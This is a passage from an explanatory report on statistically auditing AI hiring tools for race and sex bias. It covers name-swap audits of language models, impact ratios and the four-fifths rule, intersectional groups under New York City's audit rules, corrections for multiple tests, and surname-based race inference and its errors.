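AgentFairBench (June 2026) shows that a ratio may fail the four-fifths rule on little evidence. Morla and colleagues tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, in 34 combinations of model, task and prompt style. For each combination, they calculated the lowest impact ratio among six groups of names, defined by race and sex. One of the 34 ratios was below 0.8. It was 0.774, for a Claude Sonnet model asked to make hiring decisions directly.

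The model advanced 50.0% of the applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. With 24 synthetic profiles run twice each, these rates correspond to 24 and 31 of 48 decisions. One more decision in favour of a White man's name would have raised the impact ratio to 0.81.

The scores provide somewhat better evidence of a name effect. Morla and colleagues shuffled the group labels within each profile thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce gaps this large between the groups' average scores. After they corrected for the number of tests, the gaps remained significant in four hiring combinations, including the one with the low ratio. In all four, White men's names had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest.

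Morla and colleagues wrote half of the hiring profiles after collecting results on the first half, and White men's names came last on both halves. They give this a probability of 0.028, or 1 in 36, if names have no effect. That figure would be right if they had predicted before the first half which group would come last. Without that prediction, the relevant figure is the 1 in 6 chance that the same group would come last again by luck. Both halves also used the same small set of names, so the direction of the effect remains tentative.

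Many more runs would still have measured the gap only on these 24 profiles. One of the other models advanced 99.3% of the strong hiring profiles, 0.2% of the weak ones and 50.7% of the borderline ones, so names could change its decisions almost only on the borderline profiles. If such a model shows a 4-point gap in a test where half the résumés are borderline, it would show a gap of only 0.8 points in an applicant pool where a tenth are borderline. Morla and colleagues therefore call their ratio a screening statistic, not a finding of adverse impact.

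### Rare changes that an average hides

*Bias in the Tails* had plenty of data. Four models from 2024 wrote 982,656 summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names signalling different combinations of race and sex. Three sentences of each summary described the applicant's experience, and a fourth assessed how well that experience suited the job.

On average, summaries for different names differed by less than one word in length and by less than 0.01 in emotional tone, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but only because the sample was large.

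A few summaries changed much more, mainly in the fourth sentence and with the three open models. A classifier rated how strongly that sentence presented the applicant as taking initiative, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the rating rose from 0.08 under an Asian woman's name to 0.90 under a Black man's. The first version mentioned an ability to direct staff and the second mentioned staff management, so the jump may reflect the classifier's sensitivity as much as a difference in how the model portrayed the applicant.

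To see whether such changes could affect hiring, the researchers had two models rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10, using the résumé, the whole summary or only its fourth sentence. The summaries came from Gemma, the model whose fourth sentences varied most. The table shows how often the eight versions of an application received ratings at least two points apart, and what share of pairs would be discordant with a cutoff of 6.

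| Rating model | Text it read | Ratings 2 or more points apart | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence of the summary, nearly 9% of pairs were discordant. No group did consistently better than another, so an audit of average scores would have missed the discordance. But an employer is unlikely to show a recruiter only that sentence, and GPT-4o-mini had fewer discordant pairs with the whole summary than with the résumé itself.

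Small audits can miss rare changes in decisions. If changing the name altered the decision on one résumé in a hundred, an audit of 145 pairs would have a 23% chance of containing no such case.

Much of the instability also had little to do with names. Among the summaries whose fourth sentence changed greatly with the name, between 72% and 88% also changed greatly when the model ran again with the *same* name. *Bias in the Tails* therefore suggests running each résumé twice without changing anything and sending the unstable cases to a person. This check requires no information about race or sex, but it would miss the remaining 12% to 28%, where the name is more likely to be the cause.

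## Groups defined by race and sex together

The earlier examples compared applicants by race or by sex. Both comparisons can come out equal while one intersectional group, such as Black men, does much worse than another. Suppose a tool screens 400 people:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40% |
| Black | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 40% |
| Both races | 40% | 40% | 40% |

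The impact ratio is 1.00 for both race and sex, but the lowest ratio among the table's four combinations of race and sex is 0.60. Black men do worse than White men and Black women do better than White women, and these differences cancel in the totals.

The separate results are sufficient only if race makes the same difference for men as for women. The interaction measures how far that fails:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men)

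In the table, the interaction is (50 − 30) − (30 − 50), or 40 percentage points. If it were zero, an auditor could work out all four cells from the totals. A name-swap audit that reports only an average race gap and an average sex gap can also miss an interaction.

### Black men in two early audits

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) gives the full results of the retrieval test described in the first section. The three embedding models tested, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, were the best large open models for retrieval in April 2024. All three derive from the same language model, Mistral-7B, so they vary less than three unrelated models would.

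Each comparison between groups had 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. No whole number of tests out of 27 gives 8.6%, so these percentages may cover several cutoffs. Men's names did better in 14 of the 27 sex tests and women's in 3. The next table compares the groups that share a race or a sex.

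| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and White women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Black men did worst of any group, but an auditor who saw only the overall result for sex would have worried about women. That overall result is also hard to reconcile with the table, where women's names were favored in more tests than men's within each race. Part of the discrepancy may arise because counts of significant tests ignore the size of each difference and because each comparison selects its own top 10% of résumés.

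The choice of names complicates the result for Black men. Wilson and Caliskan chose names to reflect the relative sizes of the Black and White populations, so the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When they instead used White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, the overall race result reversed, with Black names preferred in 14 tests and White names in 6. The comparisons in the table all used the first set, so the 27 results favoring White men may partly reflect how common the names were. Rarity does not explain why Black women's names were preferred over Black men's, because those two sets were about equally common.

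The second audit used scores instead of retrieval. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They gave each résumé one random name and a random work history, education and set of skills. The groups' averages come from different résumés, so this is not a strict name-swap audit, but with so many résumés the random differences nearly even out.

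Black applicants scored 0.074 points below White applicants on average, which was not significant at the 5% level. But compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. A Black-coded name therefore lowered men's scores by 0.303 points and raised women's by 0.156, and these two effects average out to the small overall gap.

An and colleagues converted the scores into decisions by supposing that an employer advanced every applicant who scored at least 80, about 35% of them. Black men would then advance 1.4 percentage points less often than otherwise similar White men, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more often. The impact ratio for Black men would be about 0.91, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

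The published version covered five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. The two early audits had consistent results for Black men, although they used different tasks and kinds of model. Their results for women were less consistent, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5 favoured men.

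### Tests on current models

Audits from 2026 do not show the same consistent penalty for Black men, although none of them repeats the retrieval test. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested 18 models from 12 developers. Instead of using names, the prompts stated each applicant's race, sex, age group, type of citizenship and whether they had a degree. In the hiring test, every applicant wanted to be an operations manager and had eight years of relevant experience. Each model rated all 32 combinations of the five traits ten times.

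White men without degrees received the lowest average hiring rating, 92.7 out of 100. Black women with degrees received the highest, 3.66 points more. On average, women scored 0.37 points higher than men, Black applicants 1.14 higher than White applicants, and applicants with degrees 2.13 higher than those without. These differences add up to 3.64 points, so race, sex and education hardly interact. Chupilkin argues that broad racial or gender categories can obscure the disadvantage of White men without degrees, but the separate differences predict it almost exactly. More than half of the gap comes from the degree, which an employer may be entitled to consider. Since nearly every rating was high, a typical cutoff might not have rejected anyone.

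Besides the four significant hiring results in which White men's names came last, Morla and colleagues found two that fell just short of significance. In one, Claude Haiku had to reason step by step before deciding, and Black men's names came last, 4.5 points below the highest group, the widest spread in the study. In the other, the same model could ask for more information first, and White men's names came last. These results are weak evidence of a penalty for Black men, but they suggest that the lowest group could change with the prompt.

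Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for twelve versions of each résumé, covering six racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Within every group, all five models gave the male version a higher average salary, whether they acted as a regular recruiter or a senior human-resources expert. However, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as sex.

Other large audits have the data to compare these groups but report only the separate effects of race and sex. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* crossed race and sex in its gender test but does not report the gap for each combination. The race gap of −0.16 points for Llama-3.3-70B could mean that race had almost no effect for either sex. With equal numbers of men and women, it could also be the average of a 3-point gap against Black men and a 3.3-point gap in favour of Black women. Vohra and Ravikiran used names from eight race-and-sex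 groups, but their 36 planned contrasts covered only four group comparisons in each domain and format, too few to test every combination.

### Fourteen cells in New York

An outcome audit needs enough real applicants in every combination of race and sex. New York uses seven categories of race and ethnicity, so splitting each by sex gives 14 combinations. Under *Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, an auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each combination by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate among the combinations.

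In the city's first worked example, the ratio for women as a whole is 0.979, which suggests almost no difference between the sexes, but these extra ratios show differences within racial groups. The tool advanced 52.0% of Asian men and 45.8% of Asian women, compared with 42.0% of Black men and 45.7% of Black women.

An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit summary must then justify the exclusion and give the category's size and selection or scoring rate, so a reader can still calculate the missing ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection added this option after public comments on its second draft. Lawyers Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, describe it as consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines.

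In the same example, 2% of the 2,571 people in the 14 cells is about 51. Three cells are smaller than that: Native American men, Native American women and Pacific Islander women. The tool advanced 7 of the 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.79, the only one below 0.8. That ratio is very unreliable, because advancing one more of the 17 would have raised it to 0.90. If the auditor left out the three small cells, the lowest remaining ratio would be 0.81, for Black men, so none would fail.

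A group's share of applicants is a poor guide to the reliability of its selection rate, because precision depends on the number of people in the group. In the city's other example, with 168 applicants, groups of four are above the 2% limit and stay in the audit. In an audit of 100,000 applicants pooled from many employers, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though a selection rate of 30% in a group that large would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

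### Dividing by the highest rate

The highest of many observed selection rates is usually above that group's long-run rate, because chance probably helped put the group first. Suppose each of the 14 cells has 40 applicants and a long-run selection rate of 30%. The standard error of each observed rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or 7.2 percentage points. The highest of 14 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.70 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed rate averages about 42%. A typical cell, at 30%, then has an impact ratio of 30/42, or about 0.71.

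The table uses the same approximation for larger cells. The last column divides the average lowest rate by the average highest rate.

| Applicants in each cell | Average highest rate | Ratio for a typical cell | Ratio for the lowest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42% | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 38% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 400 | 34% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 1,600 | 32% | 0.94 | 0.88 |

With 40 applicants per cell, about nine of the 14 ratios would fall below 0.8 on average, even though the tool treats every group equally. With 400 per cell, or 5,600 applicants in all, the lowest ratio would still typically fail the four-fifths rule.

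Real groups differ in size, and the smallest ones have the most variable rates. In the city's example with 168 applicants, three of the four Pacific Islander men scored above the median, and their 75% rate tied with that of Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100% and every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter. Leaving out very small groups reduces this problem, which is a better argument for the 2% exclusion than the unreliability of the small groups' own ratios.

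### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose the comparison group before seeing the results, such as the group with the most applicants. If an auditor did this with 14 equal groups of 40, about three of the other 13 ratios would fall below 0.8 by chance, instead of nine.

However, using a fixed comparison group can hide a disadvantage to that group. If White men are the comparison group and have the lowest rate, every other ratio is above 1 and no group appears disadvantaged. Given the results of Chupilkin and of Morla and colleagues, this is a realistic risk with current models. New York requires auditors to divide by the highest rate, so they can use a fixed comparison group there only as an addition to the required calculation.

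Significance tests account for the small numbers, but comparing 14 cells can involve many tests. If the tests were independent, comparing the other 13 cells with one fixed group at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm nearly half the time. Comparing every cell with every other takes 91 tests, and four or five of them would be significant by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 13 comparisons would need a p-value below 0.0038. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but makes real differences harder to detect. To distinguish selection rates of 40% and 30% with 80% power, an auditor would need about 630 applicants in each cell instead of 360.

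The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/13, the second with 2 × 0.05/13, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value that meets its threshold and accepts that finding and all those with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%, so if the auditor accepts many findings, some are still likely to be false.

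Vohra and Ravikiran used this method. Their five models rated applications with Black-coded names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with an uncorrected interval of 0.002 to 0.092. The interval excludes zero, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction alongside the other 35 results. They report the difference as falling below the threshold, which is more accurate than calling it zero.

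The number of significant results also depends on which tests are corrected together. Morla and colleagues had planned to correct across every combination tested, but switched to one result per combination after noticing that some combinations reused the same data. They reported that four hiring results remained significant under the revised rule, compared with six under the original rule and three under a stricter correction. An auditor who reported only the most convenient count could easily mislead an employer.

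These corrections do not change the impact ratio. A ratio of 0.71 stays in the table even if the difference is not statistically significant. To judge the lowest ratio directly, an auditor can shuffle the group labels among the applicants thousands of times and calculate the lowest ratio after each shuffle. The comparison is fair because the highest rate is inflated in the shuffled data too. If the real ratio is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, the groups probably do differ. This test, like the shuffling test that Morla and colleagues ran on scores, does not establish which group is responsible.

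A further remedy is to estimate all the cells together, so that small groups borrow strength from the rest. The model moves each observed rate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small:

adjusted rate = average + w × (observed rate − average)

w = τ² / [τ² + p(1 − p)/n]

Here *n* is the number of applicants in the cell, *p* is the average selection rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates. Suppose *p* is 30%, τ is 4 percentage points, and each cell has 40 applicants. Then *w* is 0.23, so observed rates of 42% and 18% become about 33% and 27%, and the ratio between them rises from roughly 0.43 to 0.83.

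The adjustment can hide real disadvantages in small groups. If Native American women had a true rate of 20% but only 17 of them applied, their adjusted rate would average about 29%, and the audit would show almost no disadvantage. A more refined model moves each cell towards the rate predicted from the overall results for its race and sex. This preserves more of the real differences, but it still shrinks the interaction between race and sex, which is the reason for examining the cells. The auditor also has to estimate τ from only 14 rates, so it is sensible to publish the unadjusted figures too.

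### Equal cells in a name-swap audit

A name-swap audit avoids much of this trouble because the auditor decides how large each group is. In *Bias in the Tails*, all eight race-and-sex groups had the same work histories, and a man and a woman of the same race also shared a surname. An employer might wait years for 630 applicants from a small group, but an auditor can get 630 in every group by reusing the same 630 résumés with different names.

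The auditor can also calculate the interaction directly by running each résumé under all four combinations of Black or White and male or female names. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average race gap takes about four times as many résumés if the random noise is the same for each combination, because the interaction counts each of the four results at full weight and the average gap counts each at half weight. Testing many combinations still requires a correction for multiple tests.

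Equal-sized cells are useful only if the model can identify the groups. When Keita and colleagues checked this, four models correctly identified Native American versions in only 48% of answers, even though the résumés included affiliations as well as names. A small gap for such a group could mean that the model often failed to identify it. Keita and colleagues built no Pacific Islander versions, and it is hard to think of a name that would reliably signal "two or more races", another of New York's categories.

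Equal cells also cannot show how a tool treats the real members of a small group, whose résumés may differ from those in the test. A penalty of 3 percentage points for Native American women's names would mean about 0.5 fewer advancements on average among the 17 applicants in the city's example. An outcome audit of that pool could not detect the penalty, but a name-swap audit could if the model recognised the names. However, the name-swap audit would average the penalty over résumés written mostly by other people, and names matter most on résumés near the cutoff, so the penalty for the 17 women could differ. The auditor could instead run the test on the 17 women's own résumés, but would then have only 17 pairs for each comparison.

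## Inferring race and sex when applicants do not report them

An auditor can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and applicants often don't say. US employers may invite applicants to report their race and sex, but answering is voluntary, and some employers never ask. The auditor can leave out the applicants who didn't answer, work out how much their answers could have changed the ratio (covered in a later section), or estimate their race and sex from other information.

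### From a surname to a probability

The simplest method is to look up the surname in a census table. In 2020, 91% of people named Garcia reported being Hispanic, according to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). Smith is less informative. NameCensus, a website that republishes the census tables, lists 70.9% of Smiths as White and 23.1% as Black. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors* that surnames identify Black people less well than Hispanic or Asian people because Black and White Americans share many surnames, largely as a result of slavery.

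Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) therefore adds the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. For each race, the auditor calculates:

score = P(race | surname) × P(race | place) / P(race)

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the probability of that race. P(race) is the group's share of the national population. The formula divides by it because the surname and neighbourhood shares both already reflect it, so multiplying them counts it twice.

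Suppose an applicant named Smith lives in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black and 30% White. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives the 2020 national shares used below. The shares for the name Smith are from the 2010 Census, which is close enough for an illustration.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of neighbourhood | Share of US | Score | Probability |
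|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70.9% | 30% | 57.8% | 0.368 | 24% |
| Black | 23.1% | 60% | 12.1% | 1.146 | 75% |
| Hispanic | 2.4% | 5% | 18.7% | 0.006 | under 1% |
| Everyone else | 3.6% | 5% | 11.4% | 0.016 | 1% |

If the same person lived in a neighbourhood that was 85% White and 5% Black, the probability of being Black would be only 8%.

BISG assumes that people of the same race have the same mix of surnames wherever they live. Dasanaike and Imai give a case where this can fail. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans often have different surnames and live in different places, but the census tables put them all in one Asian category.

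The surname table also leaves out about 10% of the population, because it lists only names with at least 100 bearers. For them, BISG uses the neighbourhood alone. In Florida and North Carolina, the table had no entry for 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters. Dasanaike and Imai use embeddings to estimate a rare surname's racial make-up from similar names in the table.

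### First names, people and language models

A newer version, BIFSG, multiplies each score by P(race | first name) / P(race). Suppose the applicant in the mostly White neighbourhood has a first name whose bearers are 60% Black and 30% White, with the rest split evenly between the other two rows. The probability of being Black then rises from 8% to about 46%. The Census Bureau published first names by race in April 2026, for the first time since 1990. First names also indicate sex. For most names, at least 95% of bearers are the same sex, though a few common names are split almost evenly.

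People can also assign the labels, as a coder did from interview videos for Gaebler and colleagues. Greenwald and colleagues matched small-business owners to their LinkedIn photographs, used a program to classify the faces as Black or not, and reviewed the results by hand. These labels correlated with the owners' self-reported race at 0.87, compared with 0.52 for BISG. They argue that when perceived and self-reported race differ, perceived race may be more relevant to discrimination. That is a good argument for lenders who meet their customers, but not for a model that reads only résumés and has no access to applicants' faces.

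A language model can also infer race directly. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave six models a person's name and county and asked them to choose from a list of groups. The models needed no census table and no training for the task.

### How often the labels are wrong

*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026), the largest recent validation, compares voters' self-reported race with their most probable race under BIFSG. It covers more than 38 million voters in the six southern states that record self-reported race.

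| Group | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Black | 76.0% | 77.8% |
| Hispanic | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Asian | 64.8% | 55.2% |

Much of the difference between the sexes arises because some women take a husband's surname. About 13% of Asian women and 6% of Hispanic women in the study had the surname of a partner of another race. North Carolina's older voter files show such women's previous surnames. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and shared the new one with a man of another race they lived with, BIFSG correctly labelled 10.9% using the new surname and 50.6% using the old one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. In an audit of race and sex together, inferred labels would therefore be least reliable for Asian women, who are often one of the smaller groups.

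These results used each voter's census block, an area often no bigger than a city block. Many résumés give only a town, so an employer's error rates could well be higher. In Dasanaike's test of language models, BISG used only surnames and counties and identified 48.8% of Black voters in Florida and 53.1% in North Carolina. Gemini 3 Flash identified 81.7% and 80.0%, partly because it also had first names. When Gemini was given only surnames and counties, its accuracy across all groups in Florida fell from 83.8% to 76.0%, still above BISG's 68.2%. Results also varied widely by model, and the weakest of the six identified only 43.1% of Florida's Black voters.

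These percentages are the share of Black voters whom the method labelled Black, but an auditor calculating an impact ratio needs the share of people labelled Black who are Black. That share can be much lower if the group is small. Suppose a method labels 80% of the 60 Black applicants in the invented pool as Black, along with 5% of the 400 White applicants. It then labels 68 people Black, and 20 of them, or 29%, are White.

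*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reports error rates for inferring the race of North Carolina voters. With surnames and addresses, 23.6% of voters labelled Black and 11.4% of those labelled White belonged to another group. The paper calls these false positives, but they must be shares of the people given each label, because the overall error rate was only 15.1%. Adding first names cut the overall error rate to 12.1%, and adding middle names cut it to 10.0%.

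### What the errors do to the ratio

Recall that if a fifth of the people labelled Black in the invented pool are really White, the Black selection rate appears to be 32% instead of 30%. Inferred labels can be wrong in the other direction too. If 5% of the people labelled White are really Black, the White rate appears slightly lower than the true 40%:

White rate = 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 30% = 39.5%

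The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. North Carolina's error rates would raise the ratio to 0.83 if every mistake put a member of one of these two groups in the other.

The gap shrinks in proportion to the total share of wrong labels:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 points

Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) derive this result in *ℓBISG* for two groups in the same place, with each person assigned the more probable label. An auditor who knows the error rates can divide 7.5 by 0.75 to recover the 10 points.

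The result holds only if people of the same race in the same place have the same chance of selection whatever their names. In practice, mislabeled people often differ from the rest of their group. Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG tended to miss better-off Black borrowers and to mislabel non-Black borrowers in poorer areas as Black. On a loan marketplace, the gap in approval rates between non-Black and Black applicants was 1.3 percentage points with BISG labels and 2.3 with labels from photographs.

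Errors can also make a gap look larger than it is. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) tested how well seven methods estimated racial gaps in borrowing from online lenders, using 267,212 pandemic loans to businesses whose owners had reported their race. Some methods overestimated the gaps, others underestimated them, and a few reversed their direction. The methods that labelled individuals most accurately were not necessarily best at estimating gaps, so an auditor should not choose a method on accuracy alone.

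### One label or a probability

BISG and BIFSG produce probabilities, and giving each person a single label discards part of that information. The applicant named Smith with a 75% probability of being Black counts as fully Black. Some auditors set a higher threshold, such as 80%, and leave out everyone below it. The alternative is to weight each decision by the probability:

weighted rate = sum of (probability of the group × decision) / sum of the probabilities

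A decision counts as 1 if the applicant advances and 0 otherwise. Smith would add 0.75 to the count of Black applicants and 0.24 to the count of White applicants.

Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group usually estimates group sizes better than giving each person a single label. In Florida's voter file, Chasalow and colleagues found that single labels overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while weighting understated it by 1.4. For selection rates, the better method depends on why the groups' rates differ.

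Suppose there are two sets of 100 applicants. In the first, each person's name and address give an 80% probability of being Black and a 20% probability of being White. In the second, these probabilities are reversed, and the probabilities in both sets are accurate. The table compares a tool whose decisions differ by race within each set with one whose decisions differ only between the sets.

| Tool | True rates, Black and White | With one label | With weighting |
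|---|---|---|---|
| Advances 30% of Black and 40% of White applicants in both sets | 30% and 40% (ratio 0.75) | 32% and 38% (0.84) | 33.2% and 36.8% (0.90) |
| Advances 30% of the first set and 40% of the second, whatever their race | 32% and 38% (0.84) | 30% and 40% (0.75) | 32% and 38% (0.84) |

Weighting is exactly right for the second tool and worse than single labels for the first. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the general rule. Let *A* be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, *Y* the decision, and *Z* the information used to infer the group. In a large sample:

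bias of the weighted rate = −E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] / P(A = 1)

The covariance measures whether group members do better or worse than other people with the same *Z*. For the first tool, Black applicants advance 10 points less often than White applicants in the same set, so the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.10), or −0.016, in both sets. Half of the applicants are Black, so the estimated Black rate is 3.2 points too high (0.016 / 0.5).

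Single labels can be biased by differences between groups with the same *Z* and by differences within a group between people with different *Z*, and these two biases can offset each other. Chen and colleagues tested single labels and weighting on about 17 million mortgage applications, inferring race from location alone. Single labels overestimated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting underestimated them. Raising the threshold for assigning a label from 50% to 90% increased the overestimate and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

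The weighted estimate is unbiased if *Z* contains everything the tool reads, because people with the same *Z* then receive the same decision whatever their race. But a language model reads the whole résumé, while BISG uses only the surname and address. If White applicants have more of the experience that the model scores highly than Black applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, weighting will understate the gap.

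### When the screener also reads the name

The statistical method BIRDiE tries to correct the bias by assuming instead that the outcome is independent of the name once race and place are known, as Chasalow and colleagues explain. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that its estimates closely matched the true gaps between White, Black and Hispanic borrowers but were less accurate for Asian borrowers. A screener that reacts to names violates BIRDiE's assumption. It may treat a Black applicant called Lakisha differently from a Black applicant called Emily, and the auditor is more likely to recognise Lakisha as Black.

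Suppose 30 of the 60 Black applicants in the invented pool have distinctively Black names. The auditor labels those 30 Black and everyone else White. In every row below, 30% of all Black applicants advance on average, so the true ratio is 0.75. The rows differ only in the gap between the advancement rates of Black applicants with and without distinctive names.

| Effect of a distinctive name (points) | Rate for those labelled Black | Rate for those labelled White | Ratio |
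|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 25.0% | 39.7% | 0.63 |
| −3 | 28.5% | 39.4% | 0.72 |
| 0 | 30.0% | 39.3% | 0.76 |
| +3 | 31.5% | 39.2% | 0.80 |
| +10 | 35.0% | 39.0% | 0.90 |

The largest race gap that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found was about 3 points. An effect of that size is enough here to move the ratio from 0.76 to just above the four-fifths threshold. Most of the later models in that audit favoured Black-coded names, so an outcome audit with inferred labels may be more likely to hide a disparity in current tools than to exaggerate one. Weighting doesn't solve the problem, because it also gives the most weight to people with distinctive names. Using a language model to infer race could make the problem worse if the screener associates the same names with the same groups.

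A name-swap audit does not need to infer race or sex. The auditor chooses the names and knows which group each one signals, even if the résumé is synthetic and no applicant has reported anything. The audit deliberately concentrates on distinctive names, and its result describes the effect of those names rather than the selection rate of all Black applicants.

An employer who needs an estimate for real applicants can blind the résumés before the model scores them, use the names only to infer race, and measure the effect of names separately with a name swap. Blinding makes BIRDiE's assumption more plausible, but names can still be related to the rest of the résumé. For example, women who took the surname of a husband of another race may differ from other women of their own race in education or work history.

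### New York's rule on inferred data

According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not impute race and sex or use software to infer them for the audits that Local Law 144 requires. If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor can use test data or historical data from other employers that use the same tool. The department has set no requirements for test data, except that the published summary should explain where the data came from.

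At least one auditor has used inferred labels anyway. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* reports that the sex and race labels were inferred and that the city would probably regard the data as test data. The firm left that decision to the department and warned that the data limited its conclusions. Its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the department's answer, which rules out inferred data for bias audits and doesn't exempt test data.

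The ban prevents a misleading ratio like the 0.81 above, but the substitutes also have problems. Another employer's applicants may have different qualifications and apply for different jobs, and test data may contain no real applicants. When most of an employer's applicants didn't answer, an inferred ratio with published error rates could be more informative than either substitute. But the employer should check with the department before publishing inferred figures, even as a supplement to the required audit.

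### Privacy

The main privacy argument for inference is that applicants don't have to hand over sensitive information. A UK government report, *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, suggests that inference for whole groups could let organisations look for bias without processing data that identifies individuals. US regulators have used inference because auto lenders and most other non-mortgage lenders generally aren't allowed to collect their customers' race. Without some estimate, nobody could check those lenders' decisions for discrimination, as the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains.

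An applicant who leaves the race question blank may not want the employer to know their race. Inference assigns them one anyway, possibly the wrong one, and they have no opportunity to correct it. The UK report warns that organisations using inferred data still have to comply with data-protection law. Sending names to an outside language model also gives personal data to another company, and labelling people from photographs requires the auditor to collect pictures of their faces.

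Linking applicants to records where they have already reported their race would avoid many of the errors, but it requires more access to personal data. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez note that confidentiality laws can prevent such links, which has led some organisations to develop their own inference methods. An auditor can reduce the risk by storing the inferred labels separately from the hiring system and reporting only group totals, but this doesn't answer the objection about consent.

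Asking applicants for their race and sex, and keeping the answers from both the screener and the recruiter, is better for accuracy and consent than inferring them. Missing answers still need to be dealt with, because the people who respond may differ from those who don't. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite evidence that whether people report their race is related to their economic circumstances.

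## How far a name-swap result carries beyond its test

GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants in one name-swap audit and White applicants in another. Gaebler and colleagues found that it scored the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions of the Texas teaching applications higher than the White versions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that it advanced résumés with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-coded names. The results of two more audits of GPT-3.5 don't fully match either pattern.

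| Audit | What GPT-3.5 read | What it returned | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real teaching applications | Score from 1 to 5 | Favoured minority applicants | Favoured women |
| An and colleagues | Synthetic entry-level résumés | Score from 0 to 100 | Black-coded names helped women and hurt men | Favoured women |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Short synthetic profiles for entry-level jobs | Yes or no | Favoured White applicants | Favoured men |
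| Keita and colleagues | Anonymous résumés with added names and wording | Salary estimate | Varied between groups | Favoured men |

An employer could find an audit of this model to support almost any expectation about who would lose out.

### What differs between the GPT-3.5 audits

GPT-3.5's preferences kept the same direction when Gaebler and colleagues changed the interviews, the summary and the diversity of the Texas district, so none of the three can explain the conflict on its own.

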